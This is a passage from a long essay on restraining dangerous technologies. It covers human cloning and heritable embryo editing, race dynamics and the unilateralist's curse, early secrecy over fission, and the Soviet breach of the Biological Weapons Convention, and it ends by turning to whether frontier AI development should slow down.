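Demand also seems weak. Most infertile couples have easier ways to have a child, and a clone of a dead son or daughter would be a different person with the same genes. Scientists lost a reason to improve cloning after 2006, when they learned to turn skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells. Companies sell cloned dogs and polo ponies, but Greely says these markets are not large. He suggested to Live Science that cloning had stopped being "sexy" once people could imagine editing embryos instead.

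Difficulty and weak demand explain most of the record, and the law has helped by keeping the most capable scientists and clinics away. The prohibition has therefore never faced a serious test, so its success is weak evidence that a similar law would hold if many people wanted the product and competent companies offered to make it.

### Would cloning be wrong if it were safe?

In 1997 a national commission advising President Clinton agreed that nobody should try to clone a child, because the technique was unsafe. The monkey results suggest that it is still unsafe. But the safety argument would no longer apply if the technique became safe, so a permanent ban needs another reason.

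The non-identity problem complicates the safety argument against cloning. If a cloned child is born with a weak heart but has a life worth living, it is hard to say that cloning made the child worse off, because without it the child would never have existed. This doesn't excuse the cloner, because the women who donate the eggs and lose the pregnancies are worse off than they would have been without cloning, and because most people think it wrong to choose a method of having children that is likely to cause suffering when a safer one is available.

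Salvo's *Sheep Astray*, an article in a Christian magazine, recalls objections to cloning that would apply even if it were perfectly safe. One objection, about identity, is that a clone would grow up knowing how someone else with the same genes had turned out, and the parents might expect the same outcome again. George Church unintentionally illustrated this worry in Scientific American when he said that if he discovered at 25 that he had a good ear for music, he could tell his younger twin to try it at 5. Defenders of cloning reply that identical twins share their genes and are still separate people, but twins start life together, and neither has to follow the other's example.

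Another objection is that cloning turns having a child into producing one to a specification. Critics said much the same about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which now seems ordinary, though IVF doesn't let parents choose a child's whole genome.

The case for permitting cloning is based on the freedom to have children. Cloning might be the only way for some people who make no eggs or sperm to have a genetic child of their own, and the state doesn't normally inspect people's reasons for becoming parents. The argument is respectable, but it applies to few people, and many of them could use a donor. A legislature can reasonably ban a practice that so few people need, even if the legislature's reasons other than safety are open to dispute.

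### He Jiankui's experiment

The rule against heritable editing was tested in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells. The Conversation's *Researcher claims CRISPR-edited twins are born* noted that he had reportedly changed both copies of the gene in one girl but only one in the other, which would give her little protection. The father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to a new risk for very little benefit.

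A year earlier, He Jiankui had publicly warned that "a single case of failure could kill the entire field" (quoted in Gyngell 2018, *Stumbling into the brave new world of gene editing*). Chinese guidelines discouraged such work but set no explicit penalties, according to Harvard Science Policy's *Arrival of Gene-Edited Babies*. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China changed its criminal code in 2021, and anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can now face up to seven years in prison.

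The punishment probably deterred others, but it came after the edited children were born, the third of them in 2019. In January 2026 He Jiankui told the New York Times that all three were healthy. Nobody has independently evaluated them (Zimmer, 2026), so doctors can't learn much from the one human experiment.

### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted governments to commit to a fixed period in which nobody would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. After that, each country could choose its own path, provided it acted openly. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody transferred an embryo to a uterus, according to the text reposted by UNAM Global. In April, more than 60 specialists asked the American health secretary for a "binding global moratorium",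 according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*.

Some scientists feared that a blanket halt would hold back responsible work on inherited disease. EuroStemCell's *In the Spotlight* reports that both sides agreed nobody could yet justify editing a future child. They differed over what should come next. David Baltimore's committee, which ran the 2018 summit where He Jiankui presented his work, had condemned the experiment but wanted scientists to define a path towards proper trials.

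The supporters of a moratorium also disagreed about its purpose. Eric Lander, the *Nature* article's lead author, stressed that a moratorium was not the goal. The campaigners quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* backed it because they believed careful deliberation would end in a permanent ban. People who want opposite outcomes can support the same moratorium, but only until it expires. The recombinant DNA scientists avoided this problem because nearly all of them wanted to resume their research.

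No formal global moratorium followed. In 2020 the American national academies of sciences and medicine and Britain's Royal Society said in a report that heritable editing should not be used until scientists had proved they could make precise changes reliably. They would limit early uses to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with few or no other options. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* that the academies would allow only changes that produce a version of the gene already common in people. He Jiankui's experiment met none of these conditions.

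Most national rules were already stricter than that. In a 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. South Africa came closest to permitting it in 2024, when a section of its research ethics guidelines suggested that heritable editing could be justified in principle. BioNews reports that the authors removed the section after heavy criticism. It had seemed to conflict with an existing South African law against manipulating embryos for reproduction.

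For about a decade, the US Congress has attached a provision to its yearly spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial involving edited embryos, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains. The provision formally controls only how officials spend their budget, but its effect is close to a ban because a trial needs the agency's clearance. It lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and members restored it within weeks. The provision also has a drawback for safety, because the FDA can't tell applicants what evidence would satisfy it if it may not consider their applications.

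### Why nobody can fully check an edited embryo

The most serious technical obstacle is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells do not all have the same DNA. Editing may miss its target in some cells, or change different cells in different ways. The only way to be sure that an embryo is sound would be to test every cell, which would destroy it.

Clinics test an embryo about five or six days after fertilisation, when it has around 100 cells, by removing a few cells from its outer layer. That layer becomes the placenta, while the fetus grows from a separate cluster inside. If one cell in ten has the wrong DNA and a clinic tests five, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that all five look correct. This calculation holds only if the outer cells are a fair sample of the inner ones.

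In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. About half failed to repair the cut properly, and some lost the entire chromosome. Egli told Zimmer that the consequences were "absolutely catastrophic".

The team then tried base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA and nicks one strand rather than cutting both. Jerabek and colleagues reported a large improvement in a preprint posted on 1 June 2026. They targeted two well-studied genes, one that affects cholesterol and another involved in making haemoglobin, and found no large deletions or broken chromosomes at either site. About a third of the embryos injected with the editor as a protein developed well beyond the first few divisions, but none of the 19 injected with it as RNA did.

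But seven of the nine embryos that the team could check cell by cell for the cholesterol gene were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different versions of it. The team had injected most embryos after the embryos had copied their chromosomes, so each contained four copies of the target gene instead of two. If an editor changes only some of the four, the first two cells can inherit different versions and pass them to all their descendants. Editing earlier, about 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, might prevent this, but nobody has shown that it reliably does. One of the two guide molecules that steer the editor also sent it to the wrong sites, and at the worst of these it changed about 37 percent of the DNA copies the team sequenced. The other guide caused almost no such errors.

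Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use premature. The findings were more sobering by September, when the study came out in *Nature*. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that base editing did cause some large deletions, though far fewer than CRISPR. It quotes Egli as saying that nobody can currently edit embryos safely for patients. He expected the study to discourage misuse.

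### Who needs it?

Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF, test the embryos and choose a healthy one. If the disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, about three embryos in four won't have it. Selection fails only when every embryo would inherit the disease, either because it requires two faulty copies and both parents have two, or because one copy is enough and one parent has two.

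Such couples are very rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described by Undark, estimated that they account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, and the researchers thought even that was probably too high. The academies' report put the number for beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, at no more than about 200 couples in India, then a country of 1.35 billion people. Sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands of couples whose children would all have sickle cell disease. These couples have the strongest case for editing, and most of them live far from the clinics that would offer it first.

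A larger group could use selection but have few embryos to choose from. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises the start-up Preventive, gives the example of an older woman who produces only a couple of embryos in each round of treatment. Editing might spare her many more rounds. But a clinic would have to edit her embryos before they were old enough to test, so it would edit all of them, including the healthy ones.

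### For and against editing

Supporters of embryo editing argue that it makes little sense to wait until a mutation has spread through billions of cells before correcting it. Gene therapy for someone already born can cost millions of dollars, and in 2022 a 27-year-old man died of an immune reaction to one. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. A successful edit would also spare the child's descendants. The venture capitalist Michelle Lynn Hall called early treatment "more humane" in a message quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The journalist who received the message had also heard scientists say privately that the field should be bolder.

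Supporters also reply to the objection that a future child can't consent, saying that no child consents to its genes and that parents already make irreversible decisions for their children. If a method became safe, refusing it would leave some children with painful diseases that their parents wanted to prevent. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who has edited embryos, thinks that a well-funded team could overcome mosaicism for particular conditions within a few years.

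On the other side, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue that embryo editing should not be used for at least ten years, because the medical need is small, safety is unproven and the ethical questions are unresolved. A cloned child would not otherwise have existed, which makes it hard to say that cloning harmed the child (the non-identity problem). That defence is weaker for editing, because an edited embryo might have become a healthy child without the edit. The bioethicist Ana Iltis also warned in Zimmer's report that some harms might appear only after birth.

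The most important objections unrelated to safety are about enhancement. If rich parents could buy advantages for their children, inequality might become partly genetic. Benjamin Hurlbut, who criticised Asilomar for leaving such questions out, told Undark that many parents might edit reluctantly. He imagined a parent who had suffered racial discrimination feeling obliged to change a child's skin colour. Widespread editing to prevent a disability could also suggest that people who have it should not have been born.

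Hundreds or thousands of genes influence many traits, including intelligence, and Egli doubts that anyone could safely change more than about five genes in one embryo. Editing is therefore unlikely to produce a genius for now, but companies could still sell the procedure to people who want to try.

Public opinion does not clearly favour either side. A 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries found that majorities in every country favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But in 16 of those countries, majorities also considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

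The case for heritable editing is strong for the few couples who have no alternative, if the method is safe, but weak for everyone else while embryo selection works better. That supports a prohibition now, with a procedure for reviewing narrow exceptions later. It doesn't support a permanent ban on all heritable editing, unless one believes any exception would lead to enhancement.

### The companies and the second call for a halt

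In 2025 three American start-ups showed interest in bringing edited embryos to the clinic. Bootstrap Bio made intelligence part of its pitch. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it wanted to find out whether editing could safely correct severe diseases. The third was first called the Manhattan Project and then Manhattan Genomics. Its co-founder Cathy Tie, He Jiankui's former wife, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". As of November 2025, neither Preventive nor Manhattan Genomics had disclosed which diseases it would target (Palmgren, 2025, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics.

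Three cell and gene therapy organisations had already called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing in May 2025. ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of evidence for safety, the small number of uses as other therapies improved, and the absence of an ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. In a later statement, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, the same organisations added that nobody should proceed until studies had followed edited monkeys over several generations. Macaques take four or five years to mature, so those studies could easily take longer than the ten-year moratorium.

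These organisations know the science well, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Their members treat patients who are already born, and they fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in their own therapies. That gives them a reason to want heritable editing ruled out altogether, although it doesn't make their safety argument wrong.

The Columbia preprint prompted further calls for restraint. The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler objected to Egli's view that scientists should supply the data and let others take over the discussion. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026), he supported a temporary moratorium on heritable use but opposed a ban on laboratory work like Egli's. His position is close to the 2019 proposal and has the advantage of allowing research that might justify lifting the moratorium. Critics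 answer that the same research makes misuse easier. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov told Zimmer that the Columbia team was giving "baby improvers" a "how-to manual".

### What money and travel do to a prohibition

The American government doesn't fund research that creates or destroys human embryos. The funding ban was meant to keep the state out of this research, but it also deprives the state of influence over it, so private sponsors can decide what scientists study. Nucleus Genomics will support the next stage of Egli's work, including tests on embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics normally freeze them. The company screens embryos for disease and for genes linked to height and intelligence, and it has advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "have your best baby". So far its involvement hasn't stopped Egli from reporting bad results, and he warned against clinical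 use even though the company's chief clinical officer was a co-author of the preprint.

The need for profit also encourages wider use. Even at $100,000 each, a dozen American births a year would bring in $1.2 million, a poor return on an investment like Preventive's. Investors who want a profit need ordinary IVF patients or parents who want enhancement. The biologist Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, made this point at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, where one of his slides read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". A company's promise to treat only severe disease may be sincere, but these figures will make it hard to keep.

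Companies can also spend money on changing the law, which is legitimate and may work better than breaking it. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the American restrictions. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks. But according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie also sees several states' "Right to Try" laws as a way round the federal rule. That plan looks doubtful because these laws usually cover treatments that have passed an early trial, and the spending provision prevents such a trial.

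The remaining option is to go abroad. On its website, quoted by BioNews, Manhattan Genomics argued that an American ban "would simply push it to countries with less regulatory oversight". Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and thought someone with enough money could do it in one or two years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose prohibitions had exceptions. Bootstrap Bio talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics, however, has said it will work only in the United States.

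Patients and doctors have already travelled abroad for a related procedure, mitochondrial replacement, which the American spending provision also blocks. It combines the nucleus of one woman's egg with the rest of another's to prevent diseases passed on through the small part of the genome outside the nucleus. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after completing the treatment in Mexico. The FDA later told him to stop marketing the technique.

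Travel abroad weakens a ban on heritable editing less than it would weaken a ban on dangerous viruses, because an edited child who returns home doesn't harm anyone else. A changed gene spreads only through reproduction, and a parent with one copy has an even chance of passing it to each child. The danger falls mainly on the edited child, so a country that keeps its own clinics from taking part in editing still protects some children, whatever other countries do.

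A country can also make work abroad harder by taking away its doctors' licences and, if its law allows, prosecuting them for what they do elsewhere. ISCT wants journals and funders to refuse recognition to anyone who breaks the rules. Patents help too, since the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and the newer prime editing, prohibits using either to modify the human germline. None of these measures would stop a determined billionaire, but most companies need licences, skilled embryologists and investors who expect to sell the product at home.

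A company also has less reason to leave if it can apply for permission. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes a call by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson for scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight. Governments haven't agreed on such standards or oversight, but one country can create its own. In 2015 the British Parliament allowed mitochondrial replacement if a regulator approved each case, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported eight births and follow-up of the children. An American company that wants to edit embryos has no regulator to apply to, so it must persuade Congress, wait or leave.

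## If some stop, will others go ahead?

Manhattan Genomics warned that an American ban on embryo editing would push the work to countries with weaker oversight. Kurzweil likewise expected nanotechnology to continue underground, whatever responsible people did. This argument is usually shortened to "if we don't do it, someone else will". It combines a prediction that others will succeed with a claim that they would do it worse. The conclusion that we may therefore do it ourselves could be wrong even if the prediction is right.

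### What the argument assumes

The prediction that others will go ahead means little without a date. They may succeed eventually, but if they take ten years longer, doctors may have a vaccine by then. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay. Even valuable ideas can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but by her account nobody tried hard to make a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

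Matt Clancy outlines evidence for and against the idea that inventions are inevitable. Inventors explore the possibilities haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But there may be few useful discoveries and many routes to each. The prediction that others will go ahead can also be self-fulfilling. If two laboratories each continue only because they expect the other to, both are right, even though neither needed to continue.

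Two rivals can each claim that the other would do the research worse, and at least one of them must be wrong. Even when the claim is true, racing may not be the best response. Grace built a simple model of a race to advanced AI between a careful developer and one that spends nothing on safety. Half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work passes to its rival. With one plausible set of numbers, the careful developer does best by putting all its effort into safety, although this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. With other numbers, racing is better, and she claims only that the answer isn't obvious.

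Whether the conclusion follows depends partly on how the harms add up. A secret can come out only once, so a second scientist who publishes it does little extra damage. Accidents are different. If a foreign laboratory is making a transmissible influenza virus, making it at home as well roughly doubles the chance of an escape. The argument is strongest when a rival will succeed soon, would do much more harm, and would do less of it if we got there first. (Whether one scientist may take a job because another would take it is a further question, about personal responsibility.)

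### Two kinds of race

Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. A country loses 1 unit by building, and if it builds alone, it takes 10 units from the other. These numbers are Grace's. The first number in each cell is country A's result.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B stops, A gets 9 by building and 0 by stopping. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by stopping. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. If both build, each loses 1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

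Suppose that if anyone builds, there is also a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 10 units. A country that builds alone spends 1 unit and is equally likely to gain or lose 10, so it loses 1 unit on average.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should now stop if B stops and build if B builds. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if it is confident that the other will.

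Grace points out that all these numbers are invented, but they show what the outcome depends on. If a disaster means a loss of 10 units, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 45 percent and an assurance game when it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, building is a mistake whatever the other side does. If the loss is 1,000 units, the assurance game begins at a risk of about 0.9 percent, so a small chance of a very large disaster is enough to change the game. But each side acts on the risk it believes in, so a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival doesn't.

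Verification helps in both games, but it is enough on its own only in the assurance game. Given the numbers in the second table, A should stop only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will. Inspectors who raise A's confidence from 50 to 90 percent therefore change its decision without any threat or payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would build even if it were certain that B had stopped, because it would gain 9 units by cheating. Inspectors are still necessary, since nobody can punish cheating they don't detect, but the agreement also needs a penalty worth more than 9 units. The inspectors must also detect cheating before the rival finishes the weapon, because after that the other country has already lost.

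Probably almost nobody who understands the danger of mirror bacteria would want to build them. Embryo editing is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company selling it could take its rivals' customers while the children bore most of the risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous step may go ahead even when nobody is racing. Suppose ten teams could each release an engineered organism, and all want only what is best for everyone. The release would do more harm than good, but each team has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one team releases it is about 40 percent. With twenty teams, that chance rises to 64 percent.

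Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If N teams each independently have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they ruined large areas of farmland.

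Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less.

The 40 percent figure assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and use the same methods will often be wrong together, and if their errors matched perfectly, the chance would stay at 5 percent. But nobody in the group would then correct a mistake. The scientists who predicted the yield of Castle Bravo shared one false assumption about lithium, and a vote among them would have confirmed it. The teams able to take a step are also likely to be more optimistic than average, since sceptics seldom spend years preparing for something they think should not happen.

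Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The simplest is for the teams to share their data and reasoning, though this fails if the information is itself dangerous or if they still disagree afterwards. A team can also correct its estimate by supposing that every other team has considered the question and decided against acting. In their model, a single team should act whenever it expects any benefit, but each of four teams should act only if the benefit it expects is at least as large as the typical error in its estimate.

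Few people can do that calculation for a real decision, so the remaining remedy is to defer to the group. Team members can keep their opinions but follow the law, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the decision would no longer fall to the most optimistic person. Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 as an example of scientists agreeing to wait for a joint decision. They acknowledge that a vote among those able to act may leave out the millions who would live with the result. National laws have a similar weakness, since the most permissive country can still decide for the rest.

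A scientist who sees that nine capable teams have held back from a step may conclude, as the replaceability argument suggests, that one of them will soon give in. But by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, their restraint is also evidence that the step is a bad idea.

The main objection is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists, who now win prizes for originality, no longer need much encouragement to defy authority. The objection is a good one for most of science, where other people can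 refute a wrong theory, but it is much weaker for an irreversible release.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. Leo Szilard, who had worried about this since 1933, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*.

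On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if splitting uranium did release neutrons. But he also said in the letter that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

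Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing in separate experiments. Szilard later wrote that he had little doubt that night "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. He and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Fermi still disagreed but accepted the majority's view, and the Columbia physicists asked their journal to wait. On 31 March they telegraphed a better scheme to the French. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing and friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Niels Bohr, two leading British physicists and a group in Washington supported the plan, but Joliot replied that "my opinion is to publish now".

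Weart found several reasons for the refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. They also needed to be first in order to get money for work on nuclear power. An American news report had wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced its discovery. Like Fermi and Bohr, Joliot's group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

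Joliot's fear of losing the race was partly mistaken. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem, but only Columbia was doing a comparable experiment, and Columbia had agreed to wait. Earlier and clearer messages might have persuaded him, especially if Fermi had signed them. The episode also fits the unilateralist's curse. Fermi was hardly more worried about a bomb than Joliot, but Fermi deferred to his colleagues and Joliot did not, so Joliot decided for everyone.

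The next French paper, on 22 April, estimated that each split released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

Secrecy took hold only after war began that September. French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, while Americans continued for some months. In 1940 Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to withhold the discovery that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

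In June a paper from Berkeley described the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. This worked because a few journals printed nearly all the important papers, and Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. It also helped that few people still needed persuading of the danger, as German troops were overrunning France.

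This is good evidence that scientists can keep a result from a rival, but not that they can give up a technology. Breit's committee wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and several of the physicists who had argued for secrecy went on to help build it. The secrecy also hindered allies. French physicists who had escaped to England did not know the carbon result, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

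### A treaty that one side broke

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, without waiting for other countries. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, notes that for more than twenty years the convention was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

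At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest ever undertaken. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities and could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. In 1979 people in Sverdlovsk fell ill with anthrax. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak.

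Western governments got their first major inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government up to fifteen times to close the programme, but Gorbachev denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Talks on opening Russia's military laboratories to inspection collapsed in 1996, and three laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote. The Washington Times (2025) reported an American government finding that Russia's offensive programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. Russia denies having any illegal programme, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

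Anyone who predicted in 1969 that others would go ahead was therefore right, but it doesn't follow that the United States should have continued. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet delivery systems could reach Europe and China but no American state except Alaska. Continuing might also have helped the Soviet programme. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a visible precursor in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. This supports the reasoning Joy admired, that a country that invents such weapons helps its enemies acquire them.

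American officials also undermined their own government's assurances. After the 1969 announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing. They stopped in mid-1971, once the White House and the CIA found out. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the lie did not affect the Soviet decision, but in an assurance game such a message gives the other side a reason to continue.

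Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because vaccine factories and weapons factories can use much of the same equipment. But inspections would have made it harder to hide such a large programme for almost two decades. Negotiations to add a binding verification system to the convention began in the 1990s and halted in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) nevertheless credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The convention probably deserves only some of the credit, because such weapons are also hard to aim and may infect the side that uses them.

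Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are trying again to strengthen it. By 18 August 2026 a working group had formally agreed on about 90 percent of a draft report, but members still disagreed on verification and other subjects. The group works by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. The next session opens in Geneva on 7 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the report is due before a conference of all members in 2027.

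### Technologies that people did not pursue

Grace argues that the pressure to build whatever is profitable is weaker than people suppose. She lists valuable technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human cloning. By her account, American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

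Her organisation, AI Impacts, has tried to make the idea more exact. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would not have fallen on them directly. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, estimates that some countries lose $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by resisting nuclear power. It also estimates that 100,000 to a million lives were lost because volunteers were not deliberately infected to test COVID-19 vaccines sooner. If these figures are even roughly right, people can resist a strong incentive, but they may also do so when they shouldn't.

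The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more examples. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) says that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. They also dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft and for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas described a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more analysis.

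A technology can fail for reasons other than restraint. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation. Human cloning is on Grace's list too, though difficulty and lack of demand mostly explain its absence. She concedes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful. Maas acknowledges that cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic infighting explain many cases, and finds only a few in which concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive.

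Maas replies, fairly, that people forget technologies nobody built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they undercount real restraint. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence of such restraint, because the weapon plainly worked and many of the governments had rivals. But some of those governments held back partly because a nuclear-armed ally could protect them, which made stopping much less dangerous.

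The cases are therefore stronger evidence that development isn't inevitable than that any particular halt would succeed. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no profit along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas finds these features weak or missing in AI. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly contrasts AI with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later.

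## Should work on more capable AI proceed?

Although AI lacks most of the features that Maas thought made restraint easier, by 2026 some of the people building it were among those asking most publicly for a slower pace. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), each held back large training runs that year to work on safety, but both kept building stronger models. People now disagree about how much the companies should slow down and whether anyone should build superintelligence.

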